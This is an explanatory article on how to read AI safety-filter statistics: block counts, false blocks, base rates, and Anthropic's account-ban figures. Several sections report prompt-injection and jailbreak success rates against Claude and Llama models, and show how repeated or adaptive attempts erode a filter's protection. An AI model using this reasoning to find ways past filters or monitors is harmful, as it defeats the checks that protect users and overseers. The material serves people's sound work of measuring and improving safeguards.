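# What Counts of Blocked Attacks and Filtered Outputs Reveal About AI Safety

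## Blocks, misses and the terms used to count them

Companies that offer AI systems to the public use automatic filters on them, and many publish counts of blocked requests, withheld outputs and closed accounts. Security vendors publish similar counts for their products. The numbers can be very large. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous half-year.

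The figure of 11.4 million bans shows that Anthropic closed a great many accounts, but on its own it shows little else. A reader can't tell from it how many of the account holders were doing harm, how many separate people they were, or how many others did harm and kept their accounts. Anthropic bans people for breaking its usage policy, but also for breaking its commercial terms or its rules on which regions it serves, so some of them may only have signed up from an unsupported region. The eightfold rise is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from more abuse, better detection of the same abuse, a change in the rules, or banned people repeatedly opening new accounts.

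### Where filters sit

A *filter* is any automatic component that blocks or flags a request, an output, an action or an account. Most are classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories such as "seeks help with a weapon" and "does not".

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set of safeguards for an imaginary developer. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some stated level.) One classifier reads every request, rejects the harmful ones and logs each incident. If a request gets past it, the model answers, and a second classifier reads the request and answer together and can withhold the answer. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. In the worst cases, a human reviews the record and reports the user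 to the authorities.

Real systems can intervene at more points. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes and can stop an answer partway, and automated systems that look for patterns across many conversations. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, also need a filter on their actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" that sends each command through a classifier aimed at actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that after a block the agent usually finds a safer way to continue, or asks the user. These blocks can happen during ordinary work, without any attacker involved.

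### Flags, blocks, refusals and bans

A *flag* marks an item and by itself changes nothing for the user. A *block* stops the item. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, which documents the filters on the company's AI platform, lists separate fields for "detected" and "filtered". Customers can set some filters to annotate only, so that they produce flags but no blocks. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* makes a similar distinction, with detection models that flag content and safety filters that may then block the response. Some flags only select items for further review. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs a small, fast classifier that picks out anything on the subject, and a slower model then reviews it. A count of the fast classifier's flags would include a good deal of ordinary biology.

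A *refusal* is a reply in which the model itself declines, as it was trained to do. Industry labels confuse refusals with blocks. Anthropic's programming interface returns the label "refusal" when an outside classifier cuts off an answer. When the model itself refuses, the interface returns normal text without that label, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains. A developer who counts "refusals" by that label therefore counts blocks and misses every refusal by the model.

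A *ban* closes an account. It may follow many blocks or none, because companies also investigate after the fact. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists offline detection and disruption as a separate layer, alongside refusals and classifiers.

The *block count* is the number of items a filter stopped in a period, whether or not they were harmful. Items and incidents do not match one to one. Microsoft's filters score the prompt and the answer separately, each in several categories, so a single exchange can raise several flags. Someone who resends a blocked request to the same Claude model will usually get another block, which raises the count. Anthropic advises developers to retry such requests on a different Claude model, so a request logged as blocked can still end in an answer. One bannable offence can also lead to several bans, because OpenAI may close the user's other accounts as well, according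 to its *Our commitment to community safety*. The unit can also change from one edition of a report to the next. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) counted "pieces of content" sent to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material. By 2026 the company was counting "reports", each of which can hold many pieces.

Some incidents never enter a count. Anthropic's interface returns the success code for blocked requests, so a developer who monitors only errors will record none of them. Anthropic disclosed a much bigger gap in an August 2026 risk report, which The Next Web covers in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the biological-weapons classifiers and the logging on the platforms where contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000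 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges with no blocks recorded.

Anthropic later had another of its models search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming (authorised attacks intended to find a system's weaknesses). Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search is mildly reassuring, but the count of zero adds no reassurance, because it would have been the same even if the contractors had included a bioweapons programme.

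### The four cells

Suppose 10,000 requests reach a filter in a day and 100 of them are harmful. The filter stops 200 requests, of which 80 are harmful and 120 are not. Every request then falls into one of four cells:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 80 | 120 (false blocks) | **200** |
| Let through | 20 (misses) | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A *miss*, or false negative, is a harmful item that the filter let through. A *false block*, or false positive, is a harmless item that it stopped.

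The filter's log directly gives only the number in bold. An operator who also counts all traffic can subtract to get 9,800, but filling in the four inner cells requires judging individual requests. To split the 200 into 80 and 120, someone has to review the requests that were stopped. Splitting the 9,800 takes far more work, since only 1 in 490 is harmful and the filter has already missed those. The text of a request also doesn't always show whether it is harmful. A criminal and someone whose job is to remove a piece of malware may ask how it works in identical words.

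With all four cells filled in, the usual measures follow by division:

| Measure | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of all harmful items that the filter stopped | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Precision | share of stopped items that were in fact harmful | 80 / 200 = 40% |
| False-block rate | share of all harmless items that the filter stopped | 120 / 9,900 = 1.2% |
| Base rate | share of all incoming items that are harmful, before filtering | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
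| Prevalence | share of what gets through that is harmful | 20 / 9,800 = 0.2% |

Recall and precision are easy to confuse. This filter has high recall, since it catches most of the harmful requests, but low precision, since most of the requests it catches are harmless. Its precision is low even though it wrongly catches only about one in eighty harmless requests, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1.

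The *block rate* is the share of a stated set of items that a filter stopped, and it can't be interpreted without knowing the set. For example, the same filter could block 80% of harmful requests and 2% of all requests, and a company could truthfully report either figure as its "block rate".

OpenAI writes that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, "block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those on its previous models. "Potentially harmful" covers the whole top row of the table, so a tenfold rise could come from the 80, the 120, or both. OpenAI also warns that the safeguards cause friction for harmless users, who can retry on a less capable model.

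A prevalence figure also needs to name the set it describes. Before release, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with Sol would break its policy on harassment. To get the figure, it had the new model write a new last reply for past conversations, then labelled the results automatically. The estimate covers what the model writes before any outside filter acts, so it is a prevalence for the model and the base rate for a filter that checks the model's outputs.

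In a test, the tester usually picks the harmful requests in advance and so, unlike an operator with live traffic, knows the total of the harmful column. The *judge* is the person or model that decides whether a test output counts as harmful, and so whether the attempt worked. In the scheme Clymer and colleagues propose, the grade runs from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give with its safeguards removed.

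*Attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that the judge counts as successes. The two rates can differ greatly. If an attacker has 10 goals, tries each of them 20 times, and succeeds exactly once on 5 of them, the ASR is 2.5% when counted by attempts (5 of 200) and 50% when counted by goals (5 of 10).

A *compliance percentage* is the share of test responses that the judge grades as following a stated policy. OpenAI publishes such scores under the label "not_unsafe". Compliance here means following the developer's policy, but some research on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) uses the word for a model that goes along with the harmful request. An *adaptive attacker* changes the attempt in response to the filter, which a fixed list of test requests cannot do.

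### From attempts to harm

None of these figures measures harm. Calculating the harm that an AI system adds requires four quantities: the number of harmful attempts, the share of them that the filter misses, the average harm that results from a miss, and the amount of that harm that would have happened without the system. The added harm is the product of the first three minus the fourth.

Risk modellers build versions of this chain. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) break the risk from a type of cyberattack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. They estimate all four for attackers who use little or no AI, then again for attackers who use it. They built these risk models because they think developers test what an AI model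 can do and add safeguards when it crosses some threshold, but nobody measures the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it.

*Uplift* is how much an AI output adds to what a person could have done without it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes it as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it.

Clymer and colleagues calculate uplift as the difference in expected annual damage between a world with the safeguarded assistant and one with no AI assistant. Expected annual damage is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the chance of success averaged over the amounts of time people are willing to invest. Safeguards enter the formula only as lost time. The model assumes that a would-be attacker makes the same requests in the same order as with an unprotected assistant but progresses more slowly, because each request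 may first need a way around the filter. If thirty days of work become ninety, some people will give up before the end. A single block that delayed an attacker by a month would therefore change the result far more than a thousand blocks that each caused a one-second delay. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but it shows that blocks would have to slow attackers substantially to reduce expected damage much.

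A block count describes only part of the first two links in the chain. In the example, there were 100 harmful attempts and the filter missed 20% of them. The log records 200 blocks, which mix 80 of those attempts with 120 requests that were not attempts. It omits the 20 misses, as well as anyone who never tried because they had heard the filter was hard to beat. The count also doesn't measure the harm per miss. A miss may cause no harm, since OpenAI points out that severe harm requires a series of steps to succeed, and getting an answer from a model may be only one of them. A filter also can't log what would have happened without the AI system.

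Security writers call a number a *vanity metric* when it records activity and looks good but does not track risk. In SC Media's *Make the move to more meaningful metrics*, Jason Fruge of the security company XM Cyber gives patches applied and scans completed as examples. TechSpective's *Redefining ‘Success’ For Cybersecurity* (2025) describes the underlying mistake as confusing effort with impact. A vanity metric can be accurate, and security teams often report such numbers because they have no others, as a former head of security operations at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase observes in Security Magazine's *A New Way to Think About Metrics in Security Operations* (2025). The operator in the example has the same problem, with 200 in the log and no numbers yet for the other cells.

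## What arithmetic lets a block count show

A block count is the sum of a filter's true blocks and its false blocks. If N requests arrive in a period, the total is

blocks = N × [base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-block rate]

With the figures from the earlier example, the number of blocks is 10,000 × [1% × 80% + 99% × 1.2%], or about 200. The logs record only N and the number of blocks, and one equation isn't enough to determine the other three quantities.

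### Two worlds with the same count

A hypothetical service receives 10 million requests a day and blocks 50,000. In World A, 20,000 of the requests are harmful and the filter's recall is 95%, so it blocks 19,000 harmful requests and misses 1,000. The other 31,000 blocked requests are harmless. The service receives 9.98 million harmless requests in total, so its false-block rate is 0.31%.

In World B, 100,000 of the requests are harmful and recall is 30%. The filter stops 30,000 harmful requests and misses 70,000. The remaining 20,000 blocks are false, a false-block rate of 0.20%.

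| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Recall | 95% | 30% |
| True blocks | 19,000 | 30,000 |
| False blocks | 31,000 | 20,000 |
| **Block count** | **50,000** | **50,000** |
| Precision | 38% | 60% |
| Misses | 1,000 | 70,000 |

Both worlds have the same block count and the same block rate over all requests (0.5%), but World B has 70 times as many misses.

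Reading the blocked requests wouldn't reveal this, and it could mislead. A reviewer would find that 60% of the blocks in World B were justified, against 38% in World A, and might well conclude that World B had the better filter. The review would establish the number of true blocks, but that number is the number of harmful requests multiplied by the filter's recall. World B's 30,000 true blocks could come from 30,000 harmful requests and a filter that catches all of them, or from 300,000 and a filter that catches one in ten. Telling these cases apart would require a sample of the requests that got through.

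The count is also much more sensitive to the false-block rate than to recall, because there are so many harmless requests. Raising the false-block rate by a tenth of a percentage point adds about 10,000 to the count. In World B, recall would have to improve by ten percentage points to add as many. In World A, no improvement in recall could add that many, because only 1,000 attacks get through.

### Rising and falling counts

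The same equation shows why a rise or fall in the count is hard to interpret. Each row below starts from World A and changes one thing.

| What changes | New block count | New misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rise to about 30,500 | 60,000 | about 1,500 |
| False-block rate rises to 0.41% | 60,000 | 1,000 |
| All traffic grows by a fifth | 60,000 | 1,200 |
| Harmful requests fall to about 9,500 | 40,000 | about 500 |
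| False-block rate falls to 0.21% | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| Recall falls to 45% | 40,000 | 11,000 |

The last row is the worrying one because the count drops in the same way whether attackers have found a way round the filter, attackers have given up, or an engineer has fixed a rule that annoyed harmless users. In practice, several of these things happen at once and can cancel out, so a flat count isn't informative either.

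*A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) sorts security measures into four groups, which cover a system's vulnerabilities, its defences, the threats against it, and the outcome when threats meet defences. A block count doesn't fit into any one group, because it rises when threats increase and also when defences improve.

### The base-rate argument

Computer security faced a version of this problem long before chatbot filters existed. Intrusion detection systems search a computer's activity logs for signs of a break-in and raise an alarm when they find them. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Stefan Axelsson (2000) imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations and one security officer. He assumed 1,000,000 log records and two attempted intrusions a day, with each attempt leaving traces in ten records. The base rate of intrusion-related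 records was therefore 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

Suppose the detector flags all 20 of those records, and also flags 1 in 100,000 of the harmless ones. That adds about 10 false alarms, so two-thirds of the alarms are real. If recall is a more realistic 70%, precision drops to 58%. If the detector catches all 20 but has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which still sounds very good, it also flags about 1,000 harmless records, and precision is 2%.

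The base-rate fallacy in Axelsson's title is judging a positive result by the test's accuracy alone. He gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who get a wrong result far outnumber the sick.

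In general,

precision = (base rate × recall) / [base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-block rate]

For the filter in the earlier example, with 80% recall and a 1.2% false-block rate, this gives:

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 1% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 0.7% |

The rows use the same filter and differ only in their mix of traffic. The top row resembles many test sets, where half the examples are harmful. Live traffic is usually closer to the rows near the bottom.

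Stamp (2022) describes the drop in practice in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*. Stamp built a detector for attacks that misuse programs already present in Windows, and generated synthetic malicious commands to balance the data because real ones were scarce. Precision averaged 99.8% in testing. On a live stream of commands from client machines, the detector produced far more false alarms than Stamp had expected, which Stamp attributed to the base rate. The base rate alone is enough to explain them, though live commands may also have differed from the test commands in ways that raised the false-alarm rate itself.

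Axelsson noticed that the effect also works in reverse. When 99.998% of records are harmless, a record that triggers no alarm is almost certainly harmless, however bad the detector is. The same is true of AI filters. In World B, 99.3% of the requests that get through the filter are harmless, compared with 99% if there were no filter.

Accuracy, the share of all items that a filter classifies correctly, is even less useful. In World A the filter makes 32,000 mistakes a day (31,000 false blocks and 1,000 misses), so it is 99.68% accurate. If it were switched off, all 20,000 attacks would get through, but accuracy would rise to 99.80%. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, rejects accuracy because it gives a correctly ignored harmless item the same weight as a detected attack.

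Erbacher also updated Axelsson's argument with traffic figures from 2011, when one campus network received 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, which Erbacher treats as typical for research systems of the time, would raise about 442,700 false alarms an hour. An analyst can check around 12 alarms an hour, so each shift would need about 36,900 analysts. Much of that total comes from judging every packet separately, and Erbacher accepts that analysing whole sessions would reduce the problem.

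Researchers also defined their terms inconsistently. Erbacher found them using "false alarm rate" for several incompatible formulas, one of which is the miss rate, and "detection rate" for both recall and precision. One survey had compared such figures as if they measured the same thing.

Not all of this carries over to AI filters. For Axelsson and Erbacher, the bottleneck is the person who has to read the alarms, but an AI filter can block a request without human review. Low precision then hurts users with harmless requests, who don't get an answer. Axelsson also qualified his conclusion. He had assumed his base rate, and he wrote that proving detectors could never meet his standard would take as much work as proving that they could. But the formula applies to any filter. In a category where perhaps one request in 100,000 is harmful, most blocks will be false unless the false-block rate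 is also below about 1 in 100,000. A company that describes its blocks in that category as "attacks stopped" therefore needs to show that it has checked them.

One option is to wait for more than one alarm before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies" instead. An example shows why waiting might help. If 1% of users are attackers, and the filter flags 80% of their requests and 1.2% of everyone else's, there is a 40% chance that a user is an attacker after one flag. After two flags on two requests, the chance is 98% if the flags are independent, but they often won't be. A biology student whose first question triggers the filter will probably trigger it again with the second, because both are about the same subject.

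### Many attempts against one filter

A high block rate may still offer little protection against someone who keeps trying. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful attempts, so that each gets through with probability p = 1%. The chance that two attempts both fail is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

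If a filter blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt and 95% at the 299th. To keep it below 5% over 100 attempts, the filter would have to block about 99.95% of them.

Suppose 100 attackers make 100 attempts each, and a filter has an independent 99% chance of blocking each attempt. The log would show about 9,900 blocks, which looks like success, but about 63 of the attackers would get past the filter at least once.

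The formula holds only if p is the same on every try and the result of one try doesn't affect the next. Neither condition is very realistic. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's figures for *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI model reads. Strong attacks on that Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high.

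This is probably because some attacks are much harder than others. If one of 100 harmful requests always gets through and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1% after one try and still 1% after a thousand. Real requests fall somewhere between this case and one where every request has the same 1% chance on each try. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows mathematically that the chance of continued failure on any single request shrinks exponentially as attempts are added. Averaged over requests with widely varying odds, it can shrink much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because the hardest requests make up more and more of the remaining failures.

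Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this into a forecasting method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They use a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to model how the odds of success vary across requests. The share of requests that resist all N tries then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many very hard requests there are. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with about 12 points for a simpler baseline.

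The share of attacks that Opus 4.5 resisted fell from 66.4% at ten tries to 37% at a hundred. As a rough illustration, if another tenfold increase in tries shrank that share by the same factor, the model would still resist about 21% of attacks after a thousand tries. That is much better than the formula suggests, but it means about 79% of attacks would succeed, compared with 4.7% on a single try.

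Other departures from independence affect the risk in different ways. An attacker who learns from each block can raise p over successive attempts, so the formula understates the danger. An attacker who resends the same text to a filter that always gives the same verdict gains nothing. An operator who bans the account after five blocks limits k, at least until the attacker opens another account.

A judge's mistakes also build up over repeated tries. If the judge wrongly scores 1% of useless answers as successes, then after 100 tries at each goal, 63% of the attacker's goals will appear to have succeeded even if none did. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran into this problem when they gave 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open model. With one answer per request, they recorded no successes. They then collected 100 answers to each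 request. A crude judge that only looks for refusal phrases scored all 50 requests as successes, while a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were scored 25 as successes. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the question, so the higher figure includes false successes. The lower figure may too, but judging errors are unlikely to explain the whole rise from 0 to 25.

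### What a clean test result is worth

The first round of that experiment, with no successes in 50, is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true failure rate is p, then n independent trials will all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out only values of p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the largest remaining value of p, which is approximately 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

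Under the *rule of three*, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate after zero failures in n trials is about 3/n. For 50 trials, the bound is 6%. An average failure rate of one or two per cent per answer would fit both zero failures in 50 trials and the result Nguyen and colleagues got when they asked 100 times.

The rule comes from medicine, where researchers can also be tempted to call a drug safe because nobody in the trial fell ill. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. In an AI test, this means asking how well the judge recognises harmful answers, since a judge that never recognises them will find no harm in any test.

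Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety benchmarks. Zero harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. A model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts would still pass such a test 59% of the time, and a model that does so once in 10,000 would pass 95% of the time. Kaur still sees some value in clean results, since 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% and most public benchmarks are bigger than that. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean trials, so Kaur thinks developers will need some other kind of evidence for rare and catastrophic failures.

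Anthropic reported a result of this kind for a later model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of zero across 129 test scenarios for browser agents. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the upper bound is about 2.3%. The true rate could be far lower, but if it were 2.3%, an attacker with 100 independent tries would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

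The bound also covers only the kind of trial that was in the test. VentureBeat reported an example from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, 200 prompt-injection attempts all failed, which would put the bound at 1.5%. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%. Both results can be right because the 1.5% bound applies only to the first setting. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) made a similar point about an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attacks. The rule of three gives a bound of 0.05%, but only for attackers like those who had already tried, and Willison warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

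Repeated runs of the same attack scenarios can make a bound look tighter than it is. Suppose a tester writes 10 scenarios, runs each 100 times and sees no failures. Treating this as 1,000 trials gives a bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, but the tester has seen only 10 scenarios. Even if a quarter of all possible scenarios worked every time, a random choice of 10 would miss all of them about 6% of the time, so the result can't rule out that possibility. The repeated runs do give a more precise estimate of how the system behaves on each of the 10 scenarios tested.

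Statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. The 1,000 runs count as 1,000 independent runs if ρ is 0 and as only 10 if ρ is 1. Even a ρ of 0.1 reduces them to about 92. The same correction applies to prompts that paraphrase one another, which many benchmarks contain.

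Kaur found an example in the documentation for Claude 2, an old Anthropic model. Testers sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts. That is a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per answer is closer to what users experience, but readers can't calculate it because the document doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. In one of the four cases, about half of the sampled answers were affected, so the failures were not spread evenly.

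Running a prompt several times still helps to show how a model responds to that prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict over 20 runs and found that they agreed 92.5% of the time, so a single run misclassified about one prompt in thirteen. With three runs, agreement rose to 95%. More runs of the same prompts would not show how the model responds to prompts outside the set.

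Kaur extends the point to human attackers. An expert who sends 100 probes, adjusting each one based on the last, has completed one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different expert or from a fresh state. Counting each probe as a trial would make the test look up to 100 times stronger than it was.

### Claims that no observation could refute

So far the difficulty has been a shortage of data. Cormac Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that some claims about security can't be tested with any amount of data. He starts by noting that a break-in proves a system was insecure, but nothing proves that a system is secure, since a system that hasn't been broken into may still be broken into later.

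Herley concludes from this that no evidence can count against the claim that a security measure is *necessary*, meaning that any system without it is insecure. To refute the claim, someone would have to produce a secure system that lacks the measure, and nobody can ever observe that a system is secure. Herley says he used a six-character lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but this doesn't refute the rule that passwords must be longer, because the account might be broken into tomorrow.

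The weaker claim that a measure *improves* security can be tested only if whoever makes it commits to a visible difference in outcomes. Otherwise, if people with and without the measure fare equally well, a defender can always explain it. The measure may be a backup, like lifeboats on a ship that didn't sink, attackers may have had an easier way in that week, or the attack may be so rare that a real difference would show up only among millions of users. The problem is hard because any of these explanations may be true. Herley argues that, as a result, people can always cite new attacks to justify adding a measure, but no observation ever justifies dropping one, so useless measures accumulate and nobody can rank them.

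If the block count rises, a company can say that its filter is stopping more attacks, and if the count falls, that the filter is deterring them. No block count can therefore disprove the claim that the filter makes the service safer.

Herley's argument is narrower than his title, though. As he says, one successful attack can refute the claim that a measure is *sufficient*. For example, "This filter stops all requests for help with nerve agents" is testable, and probably false. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) builds on this point and proposes that security claims should develop as Karl Popper thought scientific theories do, with each counterexample forcing a revision. That is a sensible way to improve a filter, but it doesn't help show that the filter was needed.

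The argument also depends on leaving the time period open. The claim "Without this filter, someone will eventually use the model in a serious attack" can't be refuted, but an operator willing to run the experiment could refute it if it specified twelve months. Herley's standard is also close to strict disproof, while most useful statements about filters concern rates. If 299 independent attempts from some population of attacks all fail, that is strong evidence against the claim that the filter misses more than 1% of that population. It also isn't obvious that security research should be held to Popper's standard. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot reviewed calls to make the field more scientific and found little agreement about what "scientific" meant.

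The best reply to Herley, then, is to state the filter's recall on a defined set of attacks. Anyone with access can check the claim "The filter stops at least 95% of these 1,000 requests, with this judge", and blocking only 900 would refute it. Herley answers this in his discussion of passwords. One can define security as resistance to guessing and then prove that longer passwords are more secure, but the proof doesn't show whether accounts with long passwords are broken into less often. Recall on a test set has the same limitation, because it is evidence about real attacks only if we also assume that real attacks resemble the set.

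How much depends on that assumption can be worked out from the identity at the start. If an operator has measured recall and the false-block rate separately, only one unknown remains:

base rate = (blocks / N − false-block rate) / (recall − false-block rate)

In World A, the true values of 95% and 0.31% give a base rate of 0.2%, or 20,000 harmful requests, which is correct. A block count combined with two good measurements can therefore be quite informative. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors, and rises to about 30,500 if the operator believes the false-block rate is 0.21% instead of 0.31%.

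A mistake about recall is far worse. Suppose the operator in World B measures the false-block rate correctly but tests recall on an old list of attacks, of which the filter stops 95%. The calculation then gives about 31,400 harmful requests a day and fewer than 1,600 misses. The actual number of misses is 70,000, because attackers have switched to other methods and the filter stops only 30% of what they now send.

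## The counts AI companies publish

Anthropic has published how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received, and how many bans it reversed in each of four six-month periods. Dividing these figures gives the two percentages on the right.

| Half-year | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
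| Jan–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Anthropic banned 37% fewer accounts in early 2025 than in the half-year before, under the same stated rules. This drop is as hard to explain as the jump in 2026. Chatbot use was growing at the time, so it would be odd to conclude that abuse of Claude had fallen by a third. The same caution applies to reading the 2026 jump as a rise in abuse.

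### Why bans rose eightfold

The number of accounts Anthropic bans can grow eightfold without any single large cause. This would happen if the number of accounts, the share of them that break the rules, and the share of rule-breakers that Anthropic catches all doubled.

Anthropic doesn't publish its number of accounts alongside the bans, and the nearest public stand-in is revenue. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an article on an investment site, puts the company's annualised revenue at roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $65 billion in July 2026, about a sevenfold rise. If accounts had grown at the same pace, any one account's chance of being banned would hardly have changed. Accounts probably grew more slowly, since revenue also rises when existing customers spend more. The revenue figures also compare two points in time, while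 the ban figures compare six-month totals, and average revenue would have grown less between the two half-years.

Abuse may have grown too. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of training models on Claude's answers. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Even if Anthropic banned all 24,000 in that half-year, they would make up only 0.2% of the total. These accounts averaged more than 650 exchanges each, but in a ban count each one counts the same as an account that was never used.

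When Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, it estimated that customers who broke its rules had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue over the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Unlike the ban count, this figure is a share of a total, and it weights customers by how much they spent. It suggests that not all the offenders were empty accounts. But a few large customers could account for most of the money, so the figure reveals little about the millions of other offenders.

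Anthropic also said in the filing that it expanded its systems for detecting violations in August and September 2026. That was too late to affect the 11.4 million, but it will probably raise the next count even if users' behavior doesn't change. Earlier improvements could have raised the first-half count in the same way. Anthropic warned investors that users can return through replacement accounts. Someone who opens a new account every week and has it banned adds 26 bans in a half-year.

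The remaining explanation is that Anthropic now bans people for more reasons. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it might act against users who violated its Usage Policy. In the next edition, from January 2026, Anthropic (2026) added violations of its consumer and commercial terms and its Supported Region Policy. The timing doesn't fit well, because this wider wording already applied to the second half of 2025, the period before the jump, when Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts. The new text may also just describe what the company was already doing.

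Still, a company can write a rule in one period and start enforcing it strictly in the next. The regional rule could produce an enormous number of bans, because checking location at sign-up takes little effort and requires no evidence of misuse. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* explains that the rule now also covers organisations more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate.

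Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from people who lost their accounts after proving their identity with Russian documents. The complaints date from October, after the half-year in question, and give only the users' side. But the bans seem unrelated to what the users asked Claude. Anthropic doesn't break down its bans by reason, so outsiders can't tell whether regional bans make up a tenth or nine-tenths of the 11.4 million.

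### What the appeals show

By October 2026 the figures were circulating widely on the Chinese internet. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), took the low success rate of appeals as a sign that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent users than miss one guilty one. The same rate supports the opposite conclusion equally well, since it means that Anthropic reviewed and upheld about nine in ten of the disputed bans.

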